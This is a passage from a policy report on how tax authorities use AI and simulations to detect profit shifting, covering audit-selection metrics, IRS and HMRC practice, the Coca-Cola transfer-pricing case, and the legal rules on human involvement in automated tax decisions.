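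The measure of error is also doubtful. It divides the transfer price by the arm's length price, so 1 means a perfect match. The article treats a lower number as an improvement, but a price that is too low can shift profit just as one that is too high can. The simulated technology companies, which use the most AI, average 0.88, while service companies average 0.98. The technology companies therefore score better, even though their prices are 12% too low on average and the service companies' are only 2% too low.

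Moro-Visconti suggests that bank supervisors could use scores like these to decide which borrowers to examine more closely. The scores would first need to be tested on real companies.

### Government tools that simulate fraud or test policies

The IRS uses a synthetic data engine to test tax-processing systems and simulate fraud cases, according to FedScoop. Synthetic data are invented records that resemble real ones. They let developers test software without exposing anyone's tax return, and they can provide more examples of rare fraud than the real files contain. There is no sign that the engine simulates profit shifting.

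Invented cases also show only whether software recognises the kinds of fraud its developers thought of. If developers create 1,000 returns with a fake refund claim and the software catches 950, it may still miss other kinds of fake claim. Profit shifting would be harder to test this way, because somebody would have to decide which of the invented transfer prices were wrong.

Before a new policy takes effect, the UK government's Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator examines it for ways that fraudsters might exploit it. The technology news site TechRound presents the tool as HMRC's, but reports that the Cabinet Office announced it. The site credits the tool with helping to recover more than £480 million in 12 months. That money presumably came from its other function, comparing records across government, because a policy that has not started has lost no money to recover. The government plans to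 license the tool abroad, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are interested.

Simulating profit shifting under a tax law would be similar to testing a policy for fraud. But fraudsters break the rules, while a multinational can shift profit and argue that it follows them. The simulation would have to look for arrangements that are legal, or arguably legal, but that the law's drafters did not intend.

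### What officials could use a simulation for

Drafting law is the most promising use. Officials could put a proposed rule into a program like the Double Irish prototype and see which structures would still result in little tax. They can decide that a structure should not exist without knowing how many groups would use it. Fratrič and colleagues did not let their program propose changes to the law. They recommend restricting only the most serious schemes, because a broad ban could also catch ordinary business.

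A person would still have to check the results. About two-thirds of the schemes that o1-preview designed did not fully work, and the newer models were poor at telling which ones did; their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's. Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so checking hundreds of possible loopholes could cost more than running the program that produced them. A finance ministry might do better to ask for loopholes in one draft clause at a time.

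Simulations can also help auditors choose what to look for. If a treaty model shows that routing a country's dividends through Luxembourg would save the most tax, that country's officials can check which groups have recently set up holding companies in Luxembourg. If a program shows that a royalty chain works only when the Irish company is managed from elsewhere, an auditor knows to ask where its managers are. Auditors have to answer these questions from the company's records.

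A simulation calculates how much a multinational with certain tax rates and costs would gain by shifting profit. Two multinationals with the same rates and costs get the same result even if one of them prices every deal fairly, so the result is not evidence that a particular company shifted profit.

Fitting the model to one company does not solve this. An official could make the invented model match the headphone distributor, which appears to have shifted 20 million, by setting the cost parameter to 0.005. But the official got the 20 million from the comparables, which the company disputes, so the fitted model would only reproduce the official's own estimate.

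### Companies can use the same methods

Companies could use these programs as well as tax authorities. The treaty model uses public tax rates, so a company's advisers could run it for their own group. Fratrič and colleagues list making tax planning widely available as one of the possible uses of their system. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes because of the risk of misuse. They shared the full set with IRS researchers and offer it to others who want to fight tax avoidance and agree to terms of use. This restricts access to the test set, but anyone can give a language model the tax code and ask the same questions.

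A company also knows more about itself than a finance ministry does. The ministry has to guess the cost parameter in the invented model, while the company knows roughly what its advisers charge and how much trouble a new structure would cause. It also has its own contracts and forecasts. It could even build a version of STEALTH using its best guess of what auditors look for, which is one more reason for tax authorities to keep their scoring thresholds secret.

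The tax authority also has the advantage of seeing many groups' returns, so it can notice when several adopt the same structure, and the government can close a loophole for all of them at once. It also learns about schemes from rules that make advisers or companies report them. Michel (2026), in *Indicator deep dive*, a Tax Justice Network article, traces these rules to the United States in 1984. At first, only the people selling tax shelters had to report them. Since 2000, American taxpayers have also had to disclose certain transactions.

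AI could weaken the reporting rules that depend on advisers. Some countries require a report when an adviser makes the client keep a scheme secret or charges a share of the tax saved. A multinational that finds a scheme with its own software, without an adviser, may have nothing to report under those rules. Rules based on the transaction itself would still apply.

Tax authorities may also want to see the company's simulations. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) reports that draft changes to British law would widen the digital information HMRC can request, and that advisers think this could include records of how a taxpayer used AI to work out its tax. The draft does not mention AI, and HMRC could ask only for information it reasonably needs to check a taxpayer's position. For a multinational, that might include a file in which the group compared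 several transfer prices and the tax due under each. An auditor would learn much more from such a file than from the authority's own simulation, because it would show what the group considered.

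## Do the tools find more unpaid tax?

Nobody knows whether the AI tools that the IRS uses on corporations and partnerships find more unpaid tax. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) set out to measure how well the tools choose audits, but the IRS had no results from the audits the tools had chosen. There is more evidence on tools for individual taxpayers, but it is mixed.

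### Measuring a selection tool

The IRS judges its audit selection partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. These audits take staff time and burden companies that may have done nothing wrong.

Suppose a country has 1,000 multinational groups, 100 of which shift large sums. For simplicity, suppose also that audits always uncover the shifting and never change the tax of the other 900. An AI tool flags 150 groups, of which 60 are shifting profit. The other 90 go through an audit that doesn't change their tax, so the no-change rate is 60%. If officials picked 150 groups at random, they would expect to find only 15 shifters, a no-change rate of 90%. The tool finds four times as many shifters but still misses 40.

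Officials can improve the no-change rate just by auditing fewer groups. If they audit only the 50 groups with the highest risk scores, and 35 of those are shifting profit, the rate falls to 30%, but they miss 65 profit-shifting groups instead of 40.

The no-change rate also counts a small correction the same as a large one, so tax authorities also look at the tax found per audit hour. Suppose each audit takes 2,000 hours and the average shifter owes 5 million. A different tool, designed to look for large sums, also flags 150 groups. Only 45 of them are shifting profit, but they owe an average of 8 million each.

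| Method | Audits | Shifters found | Shifters missed | No-change rate | Tax found | Tax per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 150 | 15 | 85 | 90% | 75 million | 250 |
| Tool | 150 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 300 million | 1,000 |
| Tool, top 50 scores only | 50 | 35 | 65 | 30% | 175 million | 1,750 |
| Tool that looks for large sums | 150 | 45 | 55 | 70% | 360 million | 1,200 |

The tool that looks for large sums brings in 60 million more than the original one with the same staff, but it also leads to audits of 15 more innocent groups. Whether that is better depends on how heavily a government weighs the burden on those groups.

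Neither measure includes deterrence. TIGTA cites research finding that audits make other taxpayers more honest. If a tool never flagged a certain kind of company, the tax found per audit hour might still look excellent while those companies learned they were safe from audit.

A real tax authority also doesn't know how many shifters there are. It could estimate the number by auditing a random sample of the groups that the tool did not flag. If it audited 100 of those 850 groups and found five shifters, it would estimate that the tool had missed about 43, but because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 95.

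To find out whether a new tool beats the old method, officials could randomly assign half of the audits to each and compare the results. But with 75 audits per method, a gap between no-change rates of 60% and 70% could easily be luck. Officials would need about 350 audits per method to have a good chance of detecting a gap that size.

### Results at the IRS

The IRS's older scoring system for corporations is the natural benchmark for its newer models. Nearly half of the audits it led to that closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended with no change. Without a random sample of similar corporations, nobody can say how much better the system did than random selection.

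TIGTA's *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020) recommended testing new scoring formulas on recent returns as well as those from 2010 and 2011. The IRS agreed with the "spirit and intention" of reducing no-change audits but rejected specific suggestions, according to Accounting Today's *IRS wasting millions on audits with no results, watchdog says*.

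Before the IRS switched to the Line Anomaly Recommender for choosing training cases in 2021, it tested the model on old returns whose audit results it already knew. Managers told TIGTA that the model picked more returns with errors, but the details of the test are not public.

Such a back-test is useful, but it covers only groups that officials have already audited. If officials in the invented country had audited 150 groups, they could compare the new tool's scores with the audit results for those 150, but not for the other 850, where a better tool should be finding new cases.

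A randomised trial would not have this problem, and IRS staff told TIGTA that it is the highest standard of testing. The IRS did not run one for the Line Anomaly Recommender. Four years after introducing the model, the large business division had no specific data on the audits that came from it. A fair comparison would also have to account for the new examiners who work these cases, because they probably miss more than experienced ones.

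The large partnership model had no results either, because the 82 audits had not closed. In 2023 GAO recommended new codes to track the hours and results of audits like these, and the IRS disagreed. Without such tracking, the tax found per hour will be hard to calculate even after the audits close.

TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show that AI was improving its audits overall. IRS managers accepted that they could do more to monitor the models. They agreed to set up a procedure for documenting how the agency measures each model's performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. In January 2026, TIGTA's recommendations were still open. Two months later, GAO reported that the IRS had no process for ensuring that its AI spending served the agency's goals.

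### Evidence from individual returns

The IRS has tested its models for individual tax returns more thoroughly. One scores whole returns to decide which to audit, and would replace a 1969 formula that relies on the results of earlier audits. In a pilot, the new model found more tax per audit hour, but more of its audits ended with no change, the same trade-off as with the tool that looks for large sums. When TIGTA reported, the model was still a pilot and the IRS had not decided whether to adopt it.

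Another model picks out the issues to examine within a return. Before adopting it, the IRS compared it in a controlled trial with the employees who used to do this by hand, whose choices differed even on the same returns. The IRS estimates that the model freed 14 of these employees for audit work, which could bring in about $26 million a year. This gain would come from the extra audits, so it is not evidence that the model chooses issues better than the employees did.

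France has gone further in using data mining to choose audits. The tax authority reports that it used data mining to choose close to half of its business audits in 2021, but those audits accounted for a much smaller share of the tax claimed. This may be partly because specialists still choose the largest cases themselves. If so, the total tax claimed would be much the same whether the tool was good or bad at choosing smaller cases.

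### Why multinational cases are hard to learn from

The Line Anomaly Recommender does not learn from the results of past audits, but officials still need those results to find out whether it works. The IRS has a research programme that audits a random sample of individual taxpayers' returns, but it has much less information about corporations. It acknowledges that its estimate of unpaid tax does not fully cover corporate income tax or foreign activities because it lacks data.

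The labels that do exist arrive slowly, and the early ones are misleading because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. If the no-change audits in the invented country took one year and the others three, then after a year 90 audits would have closed, with a no-change rate of 100%. The rate would fall to 60% only after the third year.

A few very large cases also dominate the totals. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026) counts 743 corporate audits that closed in fiscal 2025 with the company disputing the extra tax, which came to about $8.74 billion. Of these, 55 audits, all of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, accounted for $7.37 billion. They averaged $134 million each, compared with about $2 million for the other 688. One such case could make a model look very effective or very ineffective when measured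 by tax per hour.

It is also unclear which figure should count as the right answer. Suppose an auditor proposes to add 20 million to the headphone distributor's profit. The IRS's appeals division, or its equivalent, settles for 12 million, and a later negotiation with the sister company's country reduces that to 9 million. A model trained on the 20 million learns to predict auditors' judgments. The 9 million partly reflects what the two governments were willing to trade, and it isn't known until years later.

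Tax authorities only have labels for the cases they chose to pursue. In *Externalities in International Tax Enforcement*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman studied the corrections that Denmark's tax authority made to transfer prices. They found that high-tax countries tend to challenge profits that multinationals booked in other high-tax countries, rather than in havens.

A multinational group's incentives help explain why. If an official moves 20 million of profit from a country that taxes it at 24% to one that taxes it at 25%, and the first country refunds its tax, the group loses only 0.2 million. If the profit comes from a country with a 5% rate, the group loses 4 million and has far more reason to fight the decision.

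A tool trained on these results would learn to flag dealings with other high-tax countries. The country using it could see a good no-change rate and good tax per hour, but most of the money would come from other governments, and profit would keep moving to the havens.

### Coca-Cola against the IRS

Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates make the concentrate for its drinks and sell it to bottlers, using brands that belong to the American parent. In 1996 the company and the IRS settled a dispute by agreeing on a formula known as 10-50-50. The foreign affiliate kept a profit of 10% of its sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*

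For example, an affiliate that sold concentrate for 100 and had costs of 20 would make a profit of 80. It would keep 10 and split the remaining 70 equally with its parent, so the affiliate would end up with 45 and the parent with 35.

Coca-Cola (2026), a quarterly filing, gives the company's account of what followed. The IRS checked the company's use of the formula in five successive rounds of audits, covering 1996 to 2006, and accepted it each time. In 2015, the IRS rejected the same formula for 2007 to 2009, moved more than $9 billion of income to the American parent, and demanded about $3.3 billion in extra tax.

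According to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Weighs Coca-Cola, IRS Clash Over Transfer Pricing Methodology Change-Up*, the IRS had switched to using comparables, in this case independent Coca-Cola bottlers. If the bottlers' profits implied that the affiliate in the example should keep only 15, the parent's share would rise from 35 to 65.

In 2020 the US Tax Court mostly sided with the IRS and found that the agency had not abused its discretion. But the court let Coca-Cola offset the royalties its affiliates now owed with dividends they had already paid. In 2024 the court set the final amount at $2.7 billion, or $6.0 billion with interest, which Coca-Cola paid while it appealed.

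Part of that figure depends on another company's case. The IRS had taxed Coca-Cola's parent company on royalties that Brazilian law restricted its affiliate there from paying. The Tax Court allowed this in 2023, relying on its ruling against the manufacturer 3M. An appeals court overturned the 3M ruling in October 2025. A different appeals court held a hearing on Coca-Cola's appeal in June 2026, and the appeal was still pending when the company filed its report at the end of July.

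The two sides are far apart. Bloomberg Government puts the company's reserve at $493 million, while about $20 billion is at stake. That total exceeds $6.0 billion presumably because the same method could apply to later years.

If the IRS trained a model on these returns, those up to 2006 would be labeled "correct" and those for 2007 to 2009 "wrong by $9 billion", although the company used the same formula throughout. The labels would differ because the IRS changed its method, and no model could have found that change in the returns. The tax due for those three years has also gone from $3.3 billion to $2.7 billion, and may change again.

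Coca-Cola is an extreme case, but other large adjustments are also in dispute. The Daily Upside's *Coca-Cola Shakes Up $20 Billion Tax Dispute* lists IRS claims of nearly $29 billion against Microsoft and $1.3 billion against Airbnb. A tax authority that counted claims like these as tax found by its tools would be assuming that it will win the disputes.

### More corporate audits, fewer auditors

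Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told lawmakers in 2026 that the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently, according to KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The overall figures are not enough to show whether this is true. The table combines numbers from Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* and UA.News' *New US audits of people earning $10 million or more fell 42%*. The IRS's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

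| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion | not given separately |
| Extra tax that audits proposed | $31.9 billion | $29 billion | $26.8 billion | not given |
| Audit and collection staff | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 | 17,517 (January) |
| New partnership audits | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 | up nearly 13% |
| New audits of large corporations | not given | not given | up 17% | up 44%, to 2,140 |

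Large corporate audits rose even though the number of audit staff fell from about 15,300 in fiscal 2024 to 10,500 in January 2026. Better software may let fewer people open more cases. Managers may also have moved staff from other work, since new audits of people earning $10 million or more fell by 42% in 2026. In either case, the number of audits opened doesn't measure how much unpaid tax they find.

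The fall in audit revenue is also poor evidence against AI. Both of the IRS's models for large businesses were in place by the spring of 2023. Audit revenue then rose by 41% in 2024 and fell by 35% in 2025, and the models did not change enough in that time to explain both swings. Staff numbers rose and fell with revenue, but audits take so long that much of the revenue in any year comes from cases opened earlier.

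The steep fall in partnership audits also has other causes. TIGTA attributes it to a reorganisation, delays in training and, later, the staff cuts.

The IRS's total enforcement revenue rose 3% in 2026, from $93.8 billion to $96.8 billion, and the agency reported that it was making more use of analytical tools to find risky cases. But in 2025, 87% of this revenue came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew about, and only about 7% came from audits. The 2026 rise could therefore have come entirely from collecting more of this known tax, for example through reminder letters.

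Revenue per employee isn't a reliable measure either. It rose by 88% in the IRS's automated collection system in 2025, but TIGTA warned against treating this as a productivity gain. The IRS had restarted its collection notices, and it counted staff at the end of the year, after many had left.

The 2,140 large corporate audits that the IRS opened in 2026 could be more informative, since they are about three times the 700 or so that the hypothetical comparison would need. The IRS would have to record which method chose each case and, ideally, assign some audits at random. Most results would take several years, and cases that go to court would take longer.

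## Which decisions does the law leave to human officials?

No American statute requires a person to choose which corporations the IRS audits, so software could in principle have picked all 2,140 large corporations that the agency began auditing in fiscal 2026. The rules on who decides become stricter as a case goes on, so they are weakest at audit selection, where tax authorities use AI most. The main limits at that stage are the authorities' own policies, which a company would struggle to enforce.

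### The IRS policy on choosing audits

The nearest American equivalent to a legal rule is a chapter of the staff manual, dated 10 February 2026, in which the IRS (2026) sets out how its employees, contractors and vendors may use AI. The chapter presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit or which parts of a return the audit covers. The Line Anomaly Recommender and the large partnership model, both in use, fit that description. A high-impact tool needs seven safeguards:

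- testing before the IRS starts to use it
- a written impact assessment, covering the tool's purpose, data, possible effects and costs, with an independent review
- monitoring of its performance and any harm it does
- training for the people who work with it
- human oversight, with the power to intervene and someone accountable
- remedies or appeals
- feedback from users and the public

The chapter leaves the details to guidance from the White House budget office and does not say that an official must approve each audit. It is also unclear what an appeal would mean here, because a company can appeal an adjustment, but the IRS has no procedure for appealing the decision to audit.

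The policy covers only AI, and its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. A machine learning model that flags the headphone distributor for its 1% margin would therefore normally need all seven safeguards, while a spreadsheet that flags it for the same reason needs none.

### How a tool can escape the safeguards

The official accountable for a tool, usually a manager in the unit that uses it, can override the presumption and decide that the tool is not high-impact. A tool is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on certain interests, such as privacy, civil rights or access to government services.

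IRS classifiers don't see the Line Anomaly Recommender's scores when they review the returns it selects, so the manager responsible for it could fairly argue that their judgement is the principal basis for an audit. The manager could also argue that auditing a corporation affects none of the listed interests, although an audit does force a company to hand over private records. But classifiers only see returns the model has selected, so its output may be the only basis for the decision not to audit a company it passes over.

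The manager must record the reasons. A team of specialists from across the agency then gives its opinion, the chief data and analytics officer can overrule the manager, and an internal board makes the final decision. All of them work for the IRS, and the data officer co-chairs the board.

Only the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a tool that remains high-impact, and the officer cannot delegate that power to the IRS. A waiver request must show that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and can withdraw it at any time.

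The IRS can let a pilot project run without some of the safeguards on its own authority. The policy counts a pilot as operational use, so it can affect real taxpayers. Deciding that a safeguard does not apply, or calling a tool a pilot, is therefore easier for the IRS than obtaining a waiver. A company probably could not challenge any of these choices in court, because American judges have generally treated the IRS manual as guidance for staff that gives taxpayers no rights.

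### Opening an enquiry in Britain

British tax law gives most powers to "an officer" of HMRC. Taxpayers began to argue that computer-generated notices and penalties were invalid because no officer had issued them. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC as a body do anything an officer can do, with or without a computer. The section, *HMRC: exercise of officer functions* (2024), gives six examples:

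- telling a person, trustee or partnership to file a return
- correcting a personal or trustee return
- assessing tax
- determining certain penalties
- telling a company to file a return
- determining certain penalties for stamp duty land tax, a tax on property purchases

The list does not include opening an enquiry, the British term for an audit of a return. But HMRC may do the listed things "among other things", so the omission does not settle whether the law leaves that decision to human officials.

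The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Mr Marano missed the deadline for his 2012/13 tax return, and HMRC's system automatically issued penalties, including one of £574,422. He argued that HMRC had to prove that an officer was involved. A lower tribunal found too little evidence of this, so he would have won without section 103. The Court of Appeal held that section 103 had removed the need for that proof. The section also applies retrospectively, although Whiscombe (2024), in *Q&A*, notes that it does not overturn rulings that were final before 11 March 2020.

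The judges read section 103 broadly, but Lady Justice Asplin wrote that it was "not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides had agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so her remark was not needed to decide the case. The court also expressly left open whether the section allows a process with no human involvement. *Section 103* (2020), by the law firm Travers Smith, had earlier described the provision as letting HMRC use AI to carry out its functions.

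HMRC's computer could therefore probably send the headphone distributor the letter that opens an enquiry. The law is unsettled on whether software could also decide to open the enquiry, and the argument that it could is weaker for a machine learning model than for ordinary software. The first tribunal to hear Mr Marano's case reasoned that the penalties carried officers' authority because HMRC staff had designed the programs. That reasoning works for a fixed £100 penalty but less well for a model that derives its own rules from old returns, because no officer chose the rule that flagged the distributor.

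HMRC's stated practice is stricter than the statute. Treasury minister Tomlinson told Parliament that AI helps to select cases but trained caseworkers always make the final decisions (*Tax Avoidance and Tax Evasion*, 2025). HMRC could change that practice without new legislation.

### Random checks in Germany

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code, which took effect in 2017, lets tax offices use automated risk systems to judge which cases need further investigation, on four conditions. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must examine the matters that the system flags, and they must also be able to pick cases themselves. The tax administration must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims. It may not publish details of the system that would put fair and lawful taxation at risk.

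The random cases let Germany see what its software misses, a check that the IRS lacks for corporations. In *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a discussion paper for Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, Nathwani (2024) considers the German provision narrow but a useful example of a country legislating for these tools.

Under German audit rules, audits of large businesses should follow one another without gaps, so a risk system would have little role in selecting the biggest multinationals for audit. It would mainly influence which issues the auditors look at.

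### Questions and evidence

Once an audit is open, a language model could summarise the distributor's contracts and draft the next round of questions. IRS policy forbids staff to use AI output in government business without "direct human review to confirm the veracity of the information". An employee who breaks this rule can lose their job, and the policy sets out no procedure for waiving it. Staff also may not use generative AI to write to taxpayers without checking the result, or to make binding decisions about taxpayers' rights without proper oversight.

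The review rule mainly covers factual claims. If the model's output lists a contract royalty of 4%, someone must check the contract. The rule gives less guidance when the model classifies one of the seven comparables as unsuitable, because the reviewer has no document that would prove or disprove that judgement.

The IRS has to keep its logs of AI prompts for only one year. Transfer pricing audits often last longer, so the record of what an auditor asked the model might be gone by the time a case reaches court, unless a legal duty to preserve evidence applies.

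Congress has reserved some steps for specific officials. Since 2019, only IRS employees and the agency's own lawyers may question a witness under oath on its behalf. That rule followed criticism of the IRS for hiring a private law firm to help with its transfer pricing audit of Microsoft. Congress had outside lawyers in mind, but the rule would presumably also bar a contractor's AI agent. The head of the relevant IRS division and the chief counsel must both approve in writing any "designated summons", which suspends the time limit for auditing a large corporation.

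### Changing the reported profit

In the United States, a proposed adjustment passes through several people before it becomes a tax bill, including the review panel that must approve a change of method. Federal regulations require an assessment officer to sign a summary record at the end. One signature can cover many taxpayers, so it shows that the officer formally made the assessments but not that the officer thought about each case.

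Courts rarely examine how the IRS arrived at a tax notice. *Scar v. Commissioner*, a 1987 appeal, was an exception. The IRS had sent a couple a notice about a mining venture they had nothing to do with, and the court threw it out because the IRS had not considered their return and so had not determined that they owed anything. Other courts have applied the ruling only where the notice itself reveals the mistake. An AI-drafted notice that described another company's royalties might be thrown out on this basis. A notice that described the right company but reasoned badly would probably stand, and the company would have to contest the amount instead.

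British law puts more weight on the officer's view. Nathwani separates HMRC's mechanical powers from those that need judgement. Checking whether a return has arrived and correcting an arithmetical error are mechanical. Opening an enquiry needs judgement, and so does closing one, because the officer has to state an opinion on whether the return needs changing. Choosing the distributor's comparables clearly needs judgement too.

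Nathwani writes that three of the six examples in section 103 can involve judgement, namely assessing tax, correcting returns and determining penalties. Parliament has therefore not reserved all judgement for human officials. Nathwani doubts, however, that software can have an "opinion" or a "reason to believe", which several tax provisions require. *AI in tax administration*, a Tax Adviser article on his paper, makes the broader point that the current framework assumes human officers.

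Under section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, a tax office can assess tax entirely by automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in a field of the return meant for matters that need a person's attention.

The headphone distributor could legally receive an automated first assessment. But German tax offices commonly make company assessments subject to later review, so auditors can still examine the transfer price. Officials are already handling the case by the time anyone proposes adding 20 million to the distributor's profit.

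### When a letter is not a decision

An Australian case shows what can happen when the law requires a person to make the decision. In 2014, the Australian Taxation Office told a Mr Pintarich by letter that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid. The office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest. An official had entered some details into a computer template, which generated the letter, and had not checked the text before it went out.

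In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that he should be let off the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision had to change as authorities automated more of their work, and that people must be able to rely on what an authority tells them. His argument seems a better guide for the future than the majority's. Under the majority's approach, an authority that automates badly can disown its letters, and taxpayers cannot tell from a letter whether anyone considered the matter.

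A multinational could face the same problem if it received an AI-generated message that its transfer prices were acceptable. But the requirement of a mental process could also help a company, which might argue that an adjustment was not a decision if no official had considered it. In Britain, section 103 would make that argument harder, although the Court of Appeal's remark about AI would support it.

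### Penalties

Under section 6751(b) of the US tax code, a supervisor must have "personally approved (in writing)" the initial determination of a penalty. The exceptions include penalties for filing or paying late and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means", according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office inside the IRS. The exceptions were still in the U.S. Code (*Procedural requirements*) in April 2026, and CustomsMobile has the matching regulation as of August 2026.

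The penalty for a wrong transfer price depends partly on arithmetic. Under one US test, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the net adjustment exceeds $5 million or 10% of the company's sales, whichever is lower. The rate rises to 40% if the adjustment exceeds $20 million or 20% of sales, again whichever is lower.

| Comparables in the set | Adjustment | Unpaid tax | Penalty rate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
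| All seven | $20 million | $5 million | 20% | $1 million |
| Without the two most profitable | $15 million | $3.75 million | 20% | $0.75 million |
| Without the two least profitable | $25 million | $6.25 million | 40% | $2.5 million |

Software could fill in the last two columns instantly, but the penalty depends even more than the tax on the judgement about comparables. Dropping the two least profitable ones raises the tax by a quarter and the penalty by 150%. An official must also judge whether the company's method was reasonable enough to spare it the penalty.

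A court would probably not call a transfer pricing penalty automatically calculated, but the exception that spares such penalties from supervisor approval has grown. A 2019 ruling, quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory review not required for substantial underpayment penalty*, found that no supervisor had to approve a penalty that a program had determined without a human examiner. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects that the IRS also applies the exception to its program for matching returns against income reported by others. This is awkward because a penalty needs a supervisor's approval if an examiner proposes it but not if nobody has looked at it. If an AI agent handled a transfer pricing case from start to finish, the IRS could at least argue that no supervisor had to approve the penalty.

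The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) let a supervisor approve most audit penalties at any point before the agency sends the formal notice that allows the taxpayer to go to the US Tax Court, so an auditor could discuss a $2.5 million penalty with the distributor for months before any supervisor approved it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants Congress to require approval before the IRS proposes a penalty in writing.

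British penalties also range from fixed sums to matters of judgement. For a late company return, the law sets amounts from £100 to £1,000, but an officer determines the penalty that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". HMRC must reduce some other penalties according to how much the taxpayer disclosed and how well, a judgement that is much harder to turn into a formula.

### Settlements

An IRS appeals officer can settle for less than the full adjustment if the agency might lose in court. If the officer thinks the IRS has a 60% chance of defending its $20 million adjustment, a $12 million settlement would be reasonable. A model trained on past cases could estimate those odds, and the IRS already has a tool that analyses old appeals. The policy presumes that using AI to decide whom to audit, and on what, is high-impact, but its list of such uses does not mention settlements. Its general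 definition of high-impact AI might still cover a tool that determined the settlement amount.

Under HMRC's governance code, three of its Commissioners decide its largest disputes. The department is also rewriting its strategy for when staff should settle and when they should go to court. According to the summary of an April 2026 meeting, its Professional Standards Committee supported a draft called the Tax Dispute Resolution Framework, which is meant to codify good practice without changing the basic approach (HMRC, 2026).

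At the same meeting, a presentation suggested giving the benefit of the doubt to people who query AI-generated information or decisions driven by large data sets. If HMRC followed that suggestion and its software found that the distributor's file contradicted the chief executive's public statements, HMRC would have to show that the contradiction was real before using it as leverage in a settlement.

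### Nathwani's proposed safeguards

Nathwani wants Parliament to expressly authorise the use of AI in tax decisions and to specify where HMRC may not use it. In return, taxpayers would get protections they could enforce in court. He prefers a tax-specific AI law but thinks the government may choose a weaker alternative, an HMRC charter on AI with binding duties. HMRC's existing charter only describes standards it "will aspire" to, and taxpayers have little redress if HMRC breaks them.

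Under his proposals, HMRC would have to train its models on large and representative data and retrain them at set intervals. It would test each one before use, run further tests alongside it for a transition period, and audit it every year. HMRC would also have to tell taxpayers when AI contributed to a decision that directly affects them and explain the outcome in their case. The law would set out how systems such as Connect determine a taxpayer's risk level, as far as possible without helping evaders.

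His main argument is that a faulty system can repeat the same mistake across the whole country, whereas a biased officer can handle only a limited number of cases. He cites about 11,000 Dutch parents who faced discriminatory audits over childcare benefits, and an Australian scheme that wrongly recovered A$746 million from 381,000 people.

These were mostly people with little means to fight back, so the argument is weaker for multinationals, which have advisers and can afford a court case. The data standard would also be hard to meet, because large transfer pricing cases are few and differ too much to form a large, representative set. Applied strictly, the standard might stop HMRC from training any model on such cases. The duty to explain seems more useful to a company, provided it covers audit selection, but Nathwani does not make clear whether choosing a company for an enquiry counts as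 a decision that directly affects it.

### What a multinational can enforce

European data protection law gives companies almost no protection against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The EU's Court of Justice extended this right in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

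By analogy, a tax risk score could count as the decision if officials nearly always followed it. A self-employed plumber could try that argument, but the headphone distributor could not, because the regulation protects only human beings and its preamble excludes data about companies as such. Even for human beings, a country can pass a law authorising automated decisions if the law provides suitable safeguards.

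The EU's AI Act would not normally require human oversight of a tool that chooses companies for an ordinary tax audit. The Act requires oversight for a list of high-risk uses, including some by law enforcement. But Recital 59, part of the Act's preamble, says that AI systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The oversight rules might still apply to a tool that a tax authority used in a criminal investigation.

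Human rights law has had more effect on risk scoring. Nathwani describes two cases. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because people could not find out what had contributed to their scores. Slovakia's constitutional court found similar faults in a tax authority system that scored businesses on their risk of VAT fraud. Companies can rely on some of these rights. In a 2013 case about Norwegian tax auditors who wanted to copy a server, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that companies had a right to respect for their correspondence but found Norway's safeguards sufficient.

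A multinational mostly depends on older rights that apply whether or not the authority used AI. In the United States, the formal notice must describe the basis for the tax, and the company normally has 90 days to challenge it in the Tax Court without paying first. In Germany, a company can usually discuss the auditors' findings with them at a final meeting and comment on their report before the tax office acts on it. It can then file an objection and go to court. A British company can appeal to a tribunal against an adjustment, or ask the tribunal to make HMRC close an enquiry that has gone on too long.

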